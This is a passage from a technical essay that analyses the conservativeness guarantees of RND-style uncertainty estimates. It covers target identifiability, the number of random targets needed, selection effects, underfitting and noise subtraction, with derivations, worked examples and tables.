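*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a family of networks has $q$ parameters and depends analytically on its weights and inputs, then for almost any choice of $2q+1$ inputs, any two networks in the family that agree at those inputs agree everywhere. The theorem covers activations such as tanh and the sigmoid.

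That result does not cover ReLU networks, and Sarangi and colleagues show that no finite set of inputs can identify all of them. Given any finite set of points on a line, three ReLU units can form a narrow bump that lies between the points and is zero at each of them, so networks with different bumps agree on all the data. For ReLU networks they prove a weaker result. With enough random samples, of order $Lq\ln q$ for $L$ layers, any network of the same architecture that matches the target on the samples is probably close to it on average over the distribution that produced them. This does not bound the error on inputs far from the data, which are the inputs an uncertainty estimate has to flag.

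*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) studies whether a function determines the weights that produce it, which is a different question. The imitation error depends only on the target's function, so a predictor with quite different weights could match the target everywhere.

RND makes identification easier than these single-output examples suggest, because its target has many outputs that share hidden layers. A fully connected target with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 512 outputs has 613,512 parameters, of which 101,000 are in the hidden layer and 1,001 belong to each output. Each observation gives 512 numbers, so about 1,200 observations give as many equations as unknowns, compared with about 102,000 for a single output. Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, but with an analytic activation the theorem of Sarangi and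 colleagues guarantees one from about 1.2 million observations, which an agent can collect by playing a video game for long enough.

At finite width, a target's outputs are also no longer independent, because they share the same random kernel. Even at a single input, 512 outputs are enough to estimate the kernel's scale to within about 6%, well below the 22% by which the scale varies at width 100.

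However, the theorem requires arbitrary inputs, and observations from a game are not arbitrary. If a pixel is black in every observation and black is encoded as zero, the weights attached to that pixel never affect the target's outputs, so no amount of such data can determine them. If the pixel is not black in a new room, the Bayesian is still uncertain about the target's output there, and the imitation error may be large. Identification from real data is therefore most plausible for new combinations of familiar features.

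### Can a trained predictor exploit this?

A predictor may fail to recover a target even when the data determine it in principle. Consider a linear predictor, whose output at $x_*$ is a linear combination of the target's training values, with coefficients that do not depend on the target. Its expected squared error depends only on the target's means and covariances, so the error is the same as it would be for a GP with those means and covariances. For a GP, that error is at least the posterior variance, so the same bound holds for any target with matching means and covariances, even a tiny network. In the cosine example, a linear predictor's expected error at $x=10$ is at least 1.00. Finding the frequency requires dividing one training value by another, which a linear predictor cannot do.

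Very wide predictors trained by gradient descent belong to this class, except that their own initial weights also contribute a term, which can only add error. This follows from the formula that Zanger and colleagues use for trained networks of infinite width. For a target with one hidden layer, the covariance equals the NNGP kernel at every width. A narrow target of this kind is therefore harmless if the predictor is wide enough to behave linearly. The risk comes from predictors that learn features, as networks of ordinary width do.

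Two papers use methods from statistical physics to study how much data such a learner would need. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) considers a random two-layer target and an ideal Bayesian student with the same architecture. The width is proportional to the input dimension $d$, and the number of samples is proportional to $d^2$, as is the number of parameters. The formulas rest on heuristic arguments and were checked against simulations. With few samples, the student learns only certain combinations of the target's weights. Beyond a threshold, it begins to recover the weights themselves, and its error falls faster.

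*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends this to deeper targets, which need more data. When the width far exceeds the number of samples, the ideal student behaves like the NNGP, as in the standard approximation. When the number of samples is comparable to the number of parameters, the student outperforms kernel regression even before it begins to recover the weights. A good enough predictor could therefore have an expected imitation error below the GP's posterior variance without identifying the target.

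Practical algorithms often fail to reach the best solution. In the two-layer experiments, a standard sampling algorithm got stuck in a worse solution when the target's hidden weights took only two values. Adam could recover Gaussian weights, but the training time grew exponentially with $d$. But the second paper finds that the difficulty depends on the target and is clearest when the last-layer weights are discrete. Random targets usually have continuous last-layer weights, so one can't rely on this difficulty to protect the estimate. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) reports that fitting a student of the same size as the target usually fails to recover its parameters. Its remedy is to train a larger student and then cluster the student's units. Some practitioners take the first of these steps when they make the predictor larger than the target.

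There is some evidence that RND's error fades in use. *Self-supervised network distillation* (Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš, 2023) describes how the novelty signal disappears over time as the predictor adapts, and attributes this to generalisation. This could happen because the predictor is working out the target, or because the agent has visited most kinds of states, in which case the GP's posterior variance would also be low. Telling these apart would require comparing the error with the GP's posterior variance at inputs unlike any the agent has seen.

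### Targets that change during training

Pecháč and colleagues respond to the fading signal by also training the target, with a separate objective. The target changes as it trains, so the predictor learns from outputs that the target no longer produces. The conservativeness proof does not cover this method because the target is no longer a fixed draw from a prior.

A target with frozen weights can also change if the normalisation of its inputs changes. Suppose each observation is a single number, and a program keeps updating the mean and standard deviation it uses to normalise observations while the predictor trains. Early on, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so an observation of 10 enters both networks as 3. Later, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, so the same observation enters as 0.5, while an observation of 20, which the agent has never encountered, enters as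 3.

The predictor has already learned the target's output at 3, so the new observation may have an imitation error near zero. The familiar observation is now at 0.5, where the predictor may have had no training. With the squared exponential kernel and no other data, the posterior variance at 0.5 would be above 0.99. The uncertainty estimate is then lower for the new observation than for the familiar one, when it should be higher.

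The inequality still holds for the normalised inputs, relative to a Bayesian who has seen the target's value at every normalised input used in training. It can fail relative to a Bayesian who knows only the current target's values at the observations collected so far, because the predictor was also trained on inputs normalised with earlier statistics. Fixing the normalisation statistics before the predictor starts training avoids the problem.

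## How many random targets a single estimate needs

The guarantee applies only to the average over draws of the targets, so the estimate from one draw can fall below the posterior variance even when every assumption of the proof holds. How often and how far it falls below depends on how many squared errors the estimate averages.

### How far one estimate can fall short

Suppose the targets are draws from a GP with independent outputs, and every predictor outputs the posterior mean. Given the training values, each difference between a predictor's output and its target's output at $x_*$ is then Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(x_*)$. The estimate averages the squares of $D=MB$ such differences, so

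$$\hat\sigma^2(x_*)=\sigma^2(x_*)\,\frac{\chi^2_D}{D},$$

where $\chi^2_D$ is a chi-squared variable with $D$ degrees of freedom, the sum of the squares of $D$ independent standard normal variables. Its mean is $D$, so the estimate is correct on average. Its relative standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/D}$, which is 141% for one squared error and 6% for 512.

The following figures come from the chi-squared distribution, not from Ciosek and colleagues. Multiplying the estimate by the factor in the last column makes it at least as large as the posterior variance in 95% of draws.

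| $MB$ | Draws in which the estimate is too low | 5th percentile, as a fraction of the posterior variance | Factor needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.004 | 254 |
| 10 | 56% | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 52% | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 512 | 51% | 0.90 | 1.11 |

The estimate is too low more than half the time because squared errors are skewed, with a few large ones pulling the mean above most of the others. Averaging more of them makes the shortfalls smaller but not much less frequent. In the example with one training point, where the posterior variance is 0.36, the 5th percentile of the estimate is about 0.001 with one squared error, 0.14 with ten and 0.32 with 512.

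These figures also hold for imperfect predictors, because a perfect predictor, which outputs the posterior mean, is the worst case. A Gaussian variable is more likely to fall within a given distance of its mean than within the same distance of any other point, so the target is less likely to be close to any other output. The same holds for a sum of independent squared errors. When $MB=512$, adding 11% is therefore enough for any predictor that depends on the target only through its training values, however badly it has been trained. This argument, which Ciosek and colleagues do not make, requires exact GP targets with independent outputs.

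Excess error can make underestimates much rarer. For very wide networks, the predictor's own random initialisation can double the expected imitation error, as in the earlier example. If the errors are Gaussian with twice the posterior variance, an estimate from a single squared error falls below the posterior variance in 52% of draws. This drops to 11% with ten squared errors and to less than 0.001% with a hundred.

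### The bound for a finite number of targets

Ciosek and colleagues take a more general route in Corollary 1, which uses Chebyshev's inequality. If a random variable has variance at most $v$, the inequality guarantees that it lies within $\sqrt{v/\delta}$ of its mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $v_{\mathrm{UB}}$ be an upper bound on the variance of $\hat\sigma^2(x_*)$ over draws of the targets. For GP targets the mean of the estimate is at least $\sigma^2(x_*)$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

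$$\hat\sigma^2(x_*)+\sqrt{\frac{v_{\mathrm{UB}}}{\delta}}\;\ge\;\sigma^2(x_*).$$

The printed corollary gives the margin as $v_{\mathrm{UB}}/\sqrt\delta$, but it should be $\sqrt{v_{\mathrm{UB}}/\delta}$. The printed version has the wrong units. If the network's outputs are in metres, the estimate is in square metres and its variance is in metres to the fourth power, so only the square root of that variance can be added to the estimate. For $v_{\mathrm{UB}}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the printed margin is 0.045 and the correct one is 0.45. The mistake doesn't affect the inequality for the expected error.

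Lemma 2 supplies the variance bound. It assumes a zero-mean GP with exchangeable outputs, and a predictor whose outputs stay between $-U$ and $U$. It also assumes that reordering the target's outputs reorders the predictor's outputs in the same way. If $s^2$ is an upper bound on the prior variance at $x_*$, the bound is

$$v_{\mathrm{UB}}=\frac1B\left(3s^4+4\sqrt{15}\,s^3U+6\sqrt3\,s^2U^2+4sU^3+U^4\right).$$

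One can derive it in three steps.

1. The $B$ targets are independent, so the variance of their average is $1/B$ times the variance for one target.
2. The variance of a squared error is at most its mean square, $\mathbb{E}[(f-h)^4]$.
3. Expanding the fourth power gives products of powers of $f$ and $h$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each product using the limit $U$ and the second, fourth and sixth moments of a Gaussian, which are $s^2$, $3s^4$ and $15s^6$.

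The second and third steps require clipping the predictor's outputs, because a badly trained predictor could otherwise make arbitrarily large errors. The proof of conservativeness holds with clipping, since a clipped predictor is still a function of the target's training values.

For a prior variance bound of 1 and outputs clipped at 3, the five terms are about 3, 46, 94, 108 and 81, so the variance bound is about $332/B$. The paper does not include this calculation. A margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires $332/(0.05\times0.1^2)$, or about 664,000 targets. If each predictor takes a minute to train, that is 461 days of computing. The printed formula gives about 15,000 targets, but the correct margin for that number is 0.67. If the prior variance is only estimated, the 95% confidence is also reduced by the probability that $s^2$ is too small.

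Most of the 664,000 comes from loose bounds. When the posterior variance is 1 and the predictor outputs the posterior mean, one squared error has a variance of 2. Using 2 in place of 332 reduces the requirement to 4,000 targets. Chebyshev's inequality accounts for most of the rest, because it holds for every distribution with a given variance, not just the chi-squared. Its one-sided version lowers the original 664,000 only to 631,000. The exact chi-squared percentiles give about 520 targets with one output each, which is still a lot of networks to train. Since the perfect predictor is the worst case, 520 targets are enough for any predictor that satisfies the information condition, provided the posterior variance is at most 1.

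### Why extra outputs earn no credit

The number of outputs, $M$, does not appear in the variance bound, so a target with 512 outputs gives the same bound as a target with one. Exchangeable outputs can depend on each other. In the extreme case, all 512 could be copies of the same function, and averaging their squared errors would not reduce the variance. If the squared errors of any two outputs have correlation $r$, the variance of their average is $(1+(M-1)r)/M$ times the variance for one output. This factor approaches $r$ as $M$ grows, so even with a small positive correlation, adding outputs can't reduce the variance below $r$ times the variance for one output.

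Each output of a very wide network can count as a separate random target, because the outputs are independent in the infinite-width limit. Zanger and colleagues prove that in this limit the error of one random target with $M$ outputs, averaged over those outputs, follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with $M$ degrees of freedom. They describe the independence as an artefact of the limit, in which networks don't learn features, and leave open whether it holds at finite width. Their numerical test used 512 outputs or 512 separate models, and they expected a small residual discrepancy. Under the chi-squared distribution, the standard deviation of such an estimate is 6% of its mean.

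One can calculate the loss at finite width in a simple case. Take a ReLU target with one hidden layer of width $n$, no biases and the standard initialisation, and an input so far from the data that the predictor returns 0. All the outputs share the same random kernel, whose value at the input has a relative variance of $5/n$. The relative variance of the estimate is then

$$\left(1+\frac5n\right)\left(1+\frac2M\right)-1.$$

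With 512 outputs, the relative standard deviation is 23% at width 100 and 9% at width 1,000. At width 100, the 512 outputs give about the same precision as 37 independent ones, although the correlation between their squared errors is only about 0.02. At that width, the 11% inflation would fail in roughly a third of draws instead of 5%.

At width 100, adding outputs can't bring the estimate's standard deviation below 22%, because all outputs share the same hidden layer. Drawing new targets reduces it further, since each target has its own hidden weights. Averaging over ten targets with 512 outputs each would bring it down to about 7%.

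### The practical formula and its missing margin

Ciosek and colleagues do not use the bound of Lemma 2 in practice. They replace it with a measure of how much the errors vary between targets, and acknowledge that the guarantee is then only approximate. Let $e_b$ be the squared error of the $b$-th pair, averaged over its $M$ outputs. The practical formula adds a bonus to the imitation error:

$$\hat\sigma^2(x_*)+\beta\,\hat v(x_*),\qquad \hat v(x_*)=\sqrt{\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(e_b-\hat\sigma^2(x_*)\bigr)^2}.$$

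The user sets how cautious the result is by choosing $\beta$. In the earlier numerical example with two targets, the average squared errors were about 0.11 for the first pair and 0.22 for the second, with a mean of 0.17. The spread $\hat v$ is half the difference, 0.05, so $\beta=1$ gives 0.22. With two targets, $\beta=1$ always gives the larger of the two errors.

With two targets, the estimate can be far below the posterior variance even with the bonus added. If each target has a single output and the predictor outputs the posterior mean, both squared errors are below the posterior variance in 47% of draws. The bonus depends on the spread of these same two errors, so when both are small, it is usually small too. For instance, if the posterior variance is 1 and the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.03, the estimate with $\beta=1$ is 0.03.

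The spread describes individual targets, but the margin has to cover the variation of the average of $B$ targets, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt B$. Replacing the variance bound in the corrected corollary with $\hat v^2/B$ gives $\beta=1/\sqrt{B\delta}$. For $\delta=0.05$, this is 3.2 for two targets, 1.4 for ten and 0.45 for a hundred, so the confidence level for a fixed $\beta$ depends on the number of targets. These values are only approximate, because $\hat v$ is a poor estimate when there are few targets.

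With $B=1$, the only $e_b$ equals the mean, so the spread is zero. The bonus is therefore zero for every $\beta$, and the formula has no margin. Ciosek and colleagues' claim that one target is often sufficient in practice is about their experiments.

Someone who can use only one target could instead multiply the estimate by a fixed factor. If the target has 512 nearly independent outputs, a factor of 1.11 is enough for 95% confidence at an input chosen in advance. They could also measure the spread across outputs, which is not zero when $B=1$. Unlike Lemma 2, both options rely on the outputs being independent, so they are only as reliable as that assumption.

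### Averaging targets is different from averaging errors

A single random target can also make RND's novelty scores differ from state to state before any training. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, call this "bonus inconsistency". They argue that every state should start with about the same score because an untrained agent has seen nothing.

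Yang and colleagues' method uses $N$ fixed random targets and a single predictor. Each time an input occurs, the program picks one target at random and trains the predictor towards that target's output, so the predictor gradually approaches the mean of the targets. The novelty score combines the squared distance between the predictor and that mean with an estimate of how often the input has occurred. On a toy data set, they measured how far the initial scores were from uniform using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for their method.

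For linear networks, the first part of the score provably has an expected initial value of $(1+1/N)\,x^\top\Sigma x$, where $N$ is the number of targets and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the random weights. The factor $1+1/N$ is 2 with one target and 1.1 with ten, and it never falls below 1. Adding targets can therefore at most halve the expected difference between two inputs. Some of that difference is legitimate from a Bayesian point of view, because a correct uncertainty estimate should vary between inputs before any data arrive if their prior variances differ.

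The method averages the outputs of these $N$ targets before computing one squared error per output, so they don't count as the $B$ targets in the guarantee. If the weights in the linear example are Gaussian with mean zero, the initial difference between the predictor and the mean of the targets is a single Gaussian variable for each output. For one output, the score is therefore below its expected value in 68% of draws, whether $N$ is 1 or 1,000.

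Averaging $N$ targets before computing the error also reduces the lower bound, because the mean of $N$ independent zero-mean GP draws is a GP draw with $1/N$ of the original variance. The proof of conservativeness then gives a bound of $\sigma^2(x_*)/N$ for the expected first part of the score after training. In the example with one training point, ten targets would lower the bound from 0.36 to 0.036. This is harmless for exploration, where only the relative size of the scores matters, but not for someone who reads the score as a variance. Ciosek and colleagues compute each target's error before averaging, which keeps the bound at 0.36 and also makes the estimate less noisy.

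### Choosing inputs by their scores

All these probabilities apply to an input chosen without looking at its score. A planner that picks the lowest score, as in the earlier example with ten inputs and one squared error each, selects underestimates. Averaging more errors weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose 1,000 candidate inputs each have a posterior variance of 1 and their errors are independent. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates is typically about 0.14 for $MB=10$, 0.61 for $MB=100$, and 0.81 for $MB=512$. Real candidates often resemble one another, so their errors are correlated, and a thousand of them may behave like a much smaller number of independent ones.

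A fixed threshold has a similar effect. Suppose a robot acts when its estimate is below 0.5 and asks for help otherwise. Half of its inputs are familiar, with a posterior variance of 0.1, and half are unfamiliar, with a posterior variance of 1. If $MB=10$ and the predictors output the posterior mean, the robot acts on practically all the familiar inputs and 11% of the unfamiliar ones, so about one in ten of the inputs it acts on is unfamiliar. The estimate is below the posterior variance for 56% of all unfamiliar inputs, but it is less than half the posterior variance for every unfamiliar input the robot acts on. With 512 independent outputs, the robot would almost never act on an unfamiliar input, because the estimate would have to be eight standard deviations too low to fall below the threshold.

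Whether such errors get corrected depends on how the system uses the score. An exploring agent seeks high scores, so it tends to visit inputs whose uncertainty is overestimated. The predictor then trains on those inputs, and the error there usually falls. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a fixed record of past behaviour, uses the score as a penalty instead. Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from each action's estimated value to discourage actions that the record does not cover. The agent then favours actions whose uncertainty is underestimated, and no new data arrive to correct the estimate.

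For example, suppose the record covers one action well, with an estimated value of 1 and no uncertainty. Another 100 actions aren't covered, and each has an estimated value of 1.3 and a posterior variance of 1. If the agent subtracts the true posterior variance, the uncovered actions score 0.3 and it picks the covered one. If it instead subtracts an imitation error with $MB=10$ and the errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 penalties is typically about 0.23. The action with that penalty scores 1.07, so the agent picks it over the covered one.

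An underestimate also persists once the targets are frozen. The 5% failure rate allowed by a 95% guarantee applies to draws of the targets, not to uses of the estimate. If a robot encounters the same input a hundred times without further training, it gets the same score each time. For most networks, errors also vary smoothly between inputs, so a score that is too low at one input is often too low at nearby inputs.

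One remedy is to choose a margin that covers all the candidates together. If 1,000 inputs are fixed in advance and each has at most a 0.05/1,000 chance of a shortfall, the chance of any shortfall is at most 5%, even if the errors are correlated. The system can then safely pick the lowest score. For exact GP targets with independent outputs, this requires multiplying the estimates by about 1.29 when $MB=512$ and by about 13 when $MB=10$. With the corrected corollary, it would require 1,000 times as many targets, or 664 million.

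The other remedy is to choose the input with one set of targets and estimate its uncertainty with a second, independent set. The choice then doesn't depend on the second set, so the expected error at the chosen input is again at least the posterior variance. This doubles the number of networks, and it works only if the second estimate doesn't influence the choice. If a planner rejects an input because its second estimate is high and moves on to the next candidate, it is again selecting for underestimates.

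## Why the predictor must be able to fit the targets

Designers usually build the predictor so that it can represent its target. If it cannot, the uncertainty estimate may stay high even on familiar inputs. The lower bound does not require this ability, since the earlier proof covers any predictor that depends on the target only through its values at the training points, even an untrained one.

If a predictor always outputs zero, its imitation error is the average squared output of the targets, whose expected value is the prior variance $k(x_*,x_*)$. This is never below the posterior variance, but it does not shrink with more training data. With the squared exponential kernel, the expected score is 1 everywhere, so given enough targets, a robot that asks for help whenever the score is above 0.5 would always ask. If, as before, each request counts as a loss of 1 unit and each failure as a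 loss of 100, and the robot fails on 0.1% of familiar inputs, then asking for help on a thousand familiar inputs would lose 1,000 units, while acting without asking would lose 100 on average.

The zero predictor's score can also vary for irrelevant reasons. For a ReLU target without biases, the prior variance is proportional to the squared norm of the input, so doubling the brightness of an image quadruples its score, however familiar the image is. An untrained predictor with its own random weights has an even higher expected score, which is twice the prior variance if both networks are initialised the same way.

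### The concentration result

Proposition 2 of *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* gives conditions under which the estimate does fall. It makes four main assumptions.

1. The predictors' outputs stay between fixed limits, $-U$ and $U$.
2. The predictors are Lipschitz continuous with a common constant $L$. This means that the outputs at two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs.
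3. The training loss reaches the noise level, $\sigma_A^2$, for arbitrarily large training sets. If the predictor trains on the exact outputs of a frozen target, the noise level is zero.
4. The number of training inputs $N$ and the number of targets $B$ both grow without limit.

The uncertainty estimate then shrinks to zero on the distribution that produced the training inputs. The result does not apply to inputs from outside that distribution, where a useful estimate should stay high.

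Since the expected imitation error can't be lower than the posterior variance, the posterior variance must also shrink to zero on the data distribution. The assumptions therefore rule out some priors. For example, if a GP adds an independent random value at every input, no amount of data determines the value at a new input, so no predictor can satisfy all four conditions.

Even for smooth GPs, the first and third assumptions conflict slightly. Whatever the limit on the predictor's outputs, a Gaussian target will sometimes exceed it, and the predictor can't fit the target there. The effect is tiny for reasonable limits. With a prior variance of 1 and outputs clipped at ±3, the best possible fit leaves an expected squared error of about 0.0004.

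### From training error to test error

The proof has to connect two quantities. For a target $f$ with one output, the training error is the average squared difference at the training inputs, and the expected test error is the average over new inputs from the same distribution:

$$\hat R(h)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl(h(x_i)-f(x_i)\bigr)^2,\qquad R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\bigl[(h(x_*)-f(x_*))^2\bigr].$$

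If we chose the predictor $h$ before seeing the training inputs, the law of large numbers would make its training error nearly equal to its expected error on new inputs. But training selects $h$ because it does well on the training inputs, so its training error may be misleadingly low. The usual solution is to bound the gap between the two errors for every function that training could have selected.

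The bound depends on how flexible this class of functions is. Rademacher complexity measures flexibility by how well the class can match random noise. Draw a sign $s_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, by tossing a fair coin for each training input. The complexity of a class $\mathcal H$ is

$$\mathcal R_N(\mathcal H)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\,h(x_i)\Bigr].$$

A class with only one function has complexity 0, because the coin tosses cancel on average. A class that can produce any pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ at the training inputs has complexity 1, and a low training error in such a class is no evidence of a low test error.

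The argument then has three steps.

1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between test and training error is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the squared errors, plus a term for chance variation that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.
2. If the target also stays between $-U$ and $U$, the difference $h-f$ lies between $-2U$ and $2U$. Over that range, the square changes at most $4U$ times as fast as the difference itself, so the complexity of the squared errors is at most $4U$ times that of the predictors. Subtracting the fixed function $f$ does not add any complexity.
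3. For Lipschitz predictors, the complexity shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

Together these give

$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+8U\,\mathcal R_N(\mathcal H)+4U^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

If the training error is zero for every $N$, the right side shrinks to zero, and so does the expected test error.

This is an average over new inputs, so a few may still have high scores. If the average error is 0.01, at most 10% of inputs can have an error above 0.1, because a larger share would raise the average above 0.01.

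### How slowly the bound shrinks

For the third step, Ciosek and colleagues use a result from *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004). For inputs in a cube with $K\ge3$ dimensions, the complexity of Lipschitz functions shrinks as $N^{-1/K}$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

To see why, we divide the cube into about $\varepsilon^{-K}$ cells of side $\varepsilon$. A Lipschitz function can rise or fall by about $L\varepsilon$ within each cell, independently of the others. If each training input has its own cell, the function can match any pattern of signs at a height of about $L\varepsilon$. With $N$ inputs, this is possible for $\varepsilon$ up to about $N^{-1/K}$, which gives the rate.

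| Input dimension $K$ | $N^{-1/K}$ for 20,000 examples | Examples needed to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.037 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.37 | $10^{10}$ |
| 100 | 0.91 | $10^{100}$ |
| 3,072 | 0.997 | $10^{3072}$ |

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. At that dimension, 20,000 examples reduce the factor $N^{-1/K}$ by only 0.3% from its value for a single example, so the bound is almost uninformative for real training sets. The bound also multiplies this factor by the predictor's Lipschitz constant. Doubling the data lowers the factor by about 0.02%, so this part of the bound grows if the Lipschitz constant rises by more than that with each doubling.

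von Luxburg and Bousquet show that the rate can't be improved for the class of all Lipschitz functions. But the functions that a particular network can learn may be a much smaller class. The same paper gives an example of how much this can help: for weighted sums of distances to fixed points, with a limit on the total weight, the complexity shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ in any dimension. For 20,000 examples that factor is 0.007.

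Real images also occupy a small part of the cube. The paper's more general bound depends only on how many small balls it takes to cover the possible inputs. If the images lay on a ten-dimensional surface, the relevant factor for 20,000 examples would be about 0.37, which is better than 0.997 but still gives a weak guarantee.

Users can avoid this bound by measuring the test error directly. A random target can label any input, so they can hold out some inputs, train the predictors on the rest and compute the imitation error on the held-out inputs. If 10,000 independent held-out inputs have a mean error of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected test error of those predictors is known to within about 0.002, whatever the input dimension. This doesn't violate the information condition as long as the held-out values don't influence training.

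### A predictor that contains its target

The most demanding assumption is the third, that the training loss reaches the noise level for arbitrarily large training sets. A network of fixed size can't fit an unlimited number of arbitrary labels, but a random target's outputs aren't arbitrary, because another network with a fixed number of weights produces them.

Ciosek and colleagues therefore give the predictor the target's architecture plus extra layers. If the first part of the predictor has the target's weights and the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, the predictor reproduces the target exactly, so its training loss is zero for any number of examples. This choice of weights is only one of many that fit the training data.

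The extra layers must be wide enough to pass values through. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative value, so this construction uses two units to carry a value $v$ that may have either sign: $v=\max(v,0)-\max(-v,0)$. If the extra layer comes after a target's 512 outputs, it needs 1,024 units under this construction.

The design guarantees that an exact solution exists, but the optimiser may still fail to find it.

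### Whether training finds the solution

Ciosek and colleagues support the assumption that training succeeds by citing theorems about gradient descent, including one from *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018). Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start reaches zero training loss if the network is wide enough. For a network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the required width grows as $N^4H^2$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $H$ is the number of layers. For 20,000 examples, $N^4$ alone is $1.6\times10^{17}$. Du and colleagues report that a concurrent proof by Allen-Zhu and others requires a width that grows as $N^{30}H^{30}$.

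These theorems let the network grow with the data, but in practice the predictor's size is fixed, so it will eventually be too small for any of them to apply. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks of Practical Sizes*, considerably reduce the required size. They show that the number of trainable parameters only has to grow in proportion to the number of examples, and that this rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The requirement can still be large for an exploring agent. In the standard setting of Burda and colleagues, the agent collected about 490 million observations and the predictor trained on a quarter of them, so such a theorem would require roughly 120 million parameters.

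A proof that used the special structure of the labels might need far fewer, but that structure does not always make the task easy. In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) trained student networks to imitate random teachers that had 512 inputs, layers of 50 units and depths from 2 to 20. The students were given the teacher's architecture but not its weights, and had 10 million labelled examples. The researchers reduced each teacher's output to a yes-or-no label and measured how often a student ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. Students did so nearly every time at small depths, but the rate fell to 50%, which is chance, as depth increased. For sigmoid teachers it was still 95% at depth 11 and then dropped sharply.

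Making the students deeper than the teacher, or up to twice as wide, made no significant difference, which is evidence against relying on extra layers to solve the optimisation problem. The students also had far fewer weights than there were examples (about 71,000 at depth 20, if they matched the teacher's architecture), so they almost certainly failed on the training set too.

Das and colleagues also prove a related result for networks whose units output only $+1$ or $-1$. It applies to algorithms that learn from approximate averages over the data, among which they count gradient descent. If such an algorithm uses only polynomially many averages in the depth, its improvement over guessing shrinks exponentially with depth. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends this result to other activation functions. It also notes that the earlier proof showed only that a class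 containing most random networks is hard to learn, and proves that an individual random network is hard to learn with constant probability.

Random layers make similar inputs look unrelated. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, one wide layer of sign units reduces it to about 0.71, five layers to 0.14 and ten layers to 0.015. This also raises the Bayesian's uncertainty. Under the GP that approximates the ten-layer network, observing the target at one of the inputs leaves a posterior variance of 0.9998 at the other, so a high imitation error there is correct. At the training inputs the posterior variance is zero, so any remaining error is a failure to fit.

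These hardness results all concern deep targets, so they give little reason to worry about a target with a few layers. They do suggest keeping the target shallow, since a very deep one is hard to fit. A very deep target's prior may also lead to high uncertainty even at points close to the training data.

### Underfitting raises scores on familiar inputs

A predictor can also underfit because training stops too soon. Zanger and colleagues give the equation for very wide networks. If $\epsilon$ is the vector of errors at the training inputs, then

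$$\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}=-\Theta\,\epsilon,$$

where the matrix $\Theta$ contains values of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This kernel measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output at another. Errors shrink quickly in some directions and slowly in others.

Suppose the NTK is 1 for each of two training inputs with itself and 0.98 between them. The average of the two errors then shrinks at rate 1.98, and their difference at rate 0.02. If the target's values at the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, a predictor that starts at zero has an initial expected squared error of 1 at each input. By time 10 the average of the two errors is almost zero, but the expected squared error at each input is still 0.17, and it doesn't fall below 0.005 until time 100. All of this is excess error, because the posterior variance is zero at both inputs.

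To see how underfitting affects the scores, suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the predictor outputs a fraction $a$ of the posterior mean. The identity behind the lower bound then gives an expected imitation error of $\sigma^2+(1-a)^2(1-\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the posterior variance.

| Fraction $a$ of the posterior mean | Training input ($\sigma^2=0$) | Familiar new input ($\sigma^2=0.1$) | Unfamiliar input ($\sigma^2=1$) |
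|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Underfitting leaves the score of the unfamiliar input unchanged and raises the other scores towards it. At $a=0.3$, a robot with a threshold of 0.5 would ask for help with a typical familiar input. At $a=0$, the predictor outputs zero for every input.

In this model, the familiar input still ranks below the unfamiliar one for any $a$ above zero. Real underfitting may be less uniform across inputs. If a familiar but intricate image has a posterior variance of 0.1 and an excess error of 0.6, its expected score is 0.7. A plain image with a posterior variance of 0.5 and no excess error scores 0.5, so the ranking is wrong even though both scores are conservative. An exploring agent would then keep returning to the intricate image.

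### Subtracting a leftover error as if it were noise

Ciosek and colleagues' full practical formula subtracts the noise variance $\sigma_A^2$ from the estimate and replaces any negative result with zero. This is correct if the measured error includes the noise. Suppose every target output, both in training and at the test input, has independent added noise of variance 0.25. The expected squared error is then the posterior variance given noisy labels, plus the excess error, plus 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 leaves at least the posterior variance.

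If only the training labels are noisy, there is no noise variance to subtract from the score, because the prediction is compared with the target's exact output at the test input. In the earlier example, where the noise variance was 0.25, the posterior variance at distance 0.5 from the training point was 0.38. Subtracting the noise variance would reduce a perfect predictor's expected score to 0.13.

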